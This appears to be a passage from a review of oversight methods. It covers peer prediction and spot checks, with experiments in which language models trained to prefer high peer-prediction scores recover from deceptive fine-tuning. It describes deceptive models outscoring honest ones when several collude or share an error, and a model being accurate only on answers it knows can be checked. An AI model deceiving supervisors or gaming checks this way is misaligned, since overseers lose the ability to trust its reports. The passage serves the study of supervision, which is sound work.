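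Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply in *Spot Check Equivalence* that the result depends on three assumptions. The first is that rewards add up across tasks, whereas a tournament that pays people by rank often motivates them better. The second is that the reward for a checked item is fixed, although a larger reward would make fewer checks sufficient. The third is that the careless signals agree perfectly.

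In the example, the third assumption matters most. Doubling the reward for checked grades reduces the share of grades that must be checked to 12.5% with fixed pay and 29% with rewards for agreement, so rewarding agreement still requires more checking. If careless students guessed independently, they would agree half the time, and rewarding agreement would make careful reading the better outcome without any checks. The two schemes need the same number of checks when careless students agree 82% of the time, which is as often as careful students do. Rewarding agreement requires fewer checks than fixed pay below that rate and more above it.

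In simulations, Xu and colleagues found that when workers made a moderate effort, simply rewarding agreement motivated them better than checking 60% of the tasks. Peer prediction did much worse when everyone made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on noisy reports from the others. The simulations assumed that workers who made no effort answered at random, so careless workers had no easy signal to agree on. Xu and colleagues concede that such signals are common and remain grounds for a strong criticism of peer prediction. Their example is people who label a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, because judging whether the answers are true takes more work.

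### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert although it can be very weak, predicts one model's answer before and after reading another's. If *A*ₛ is the answer it reads and *A*ₜ the one it predicts, the author of *A*ₛ scores

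$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If *A*ₛ raises the expert's probability for *A*ₜ from 20% to 50%, the score is log 2.5, or about 0.92. The idea is that an informative, honest answer helps predict what others will write, including their mistakes.

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had 135 million parameters and this training used no correct answers. It worked better than training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model.

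The choice of expert made a large difference. In another test, the researchers measured how closely each kind of score was correlated with whether an answer was correct:

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

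Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even when a score is useful. But with the largest expert, the correlation was negative, so correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can work out much of the answer by itself, so it gains less from reading another model's. They recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers to choose one. Used this way, a few checked answers do support agreement between models. But the known answers will come from easy tasks, and the results suggest that the best expert depends on how much stronger the other models are.

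The method also worked unevenly across subjects. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method could fail when too many models were deceptive. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones if one model was deceptive, but higher if two or three were. Results were better with a much smaller expert, although they were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

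Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are a stable outcome with the highest expected reward. The theorem assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs, and a second theorem relaxes this assumption if there are enough models and experts with representative beliefs. Neither theorem covers collusion. Both assume that each model has a single private answer, which it either reports or distorts, an assumption that Gao and colleagues challenged. A language model can also predict what people would say, and several models could agree on that prediction instead of reporting their private answers.

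The score partly protects against common errors. If the expert already gives a popular misconception an 80% probability, an answer that raises this to 90% scores only 0.12. But a mistake that the strong models share and the weak expert doesn't expect can score as high as a shared truth. The experiments included a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, which makes them more realistic than tests with prompted lies alone. They didn't include a population in which most models had learned to report what people believe.

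### What would have to hold?

Facts people can check can support answers they cannot only if some of the checkable questions distinguish the truth from close substitutes, such as what people believe. Suppose a reporter that gives the answers people believe is wrong on 1% of the questions that the supervisor can settle with extra effort. She would need to check 299 of these questions at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. She can find the difference much faster by choosing questions that people usually get wrong but that a record or an experiment can settle, such as a date that is wrong in every guidebook but correct in the archive. Even then, a reporter could learn to predict what the most careful available check would show, and be wrong where no check is possible. Christiano and colleagues argue that none of the richer training sets they considered removes this worst case.

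Answers people can check support those they cannot only if the model uses the rule it learned from easy questions on hard ones too. A model that could tell which answers people can check might be accurate only on those, so even a perfect record on the verified answers would not be evidence about the rest. Canavan and colleagues excluded models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

Agreement between models is useful evidence only if they agree more often when they are right than when they take a shortcut. A supervisor can measure both rates on questions with known answers, but these rates may change as the questions get harder. If careful answers start to differ while a popular or convincing answer stays easy to produce, agreement becomes misleading on the questions where the supervisor has no other evidence.
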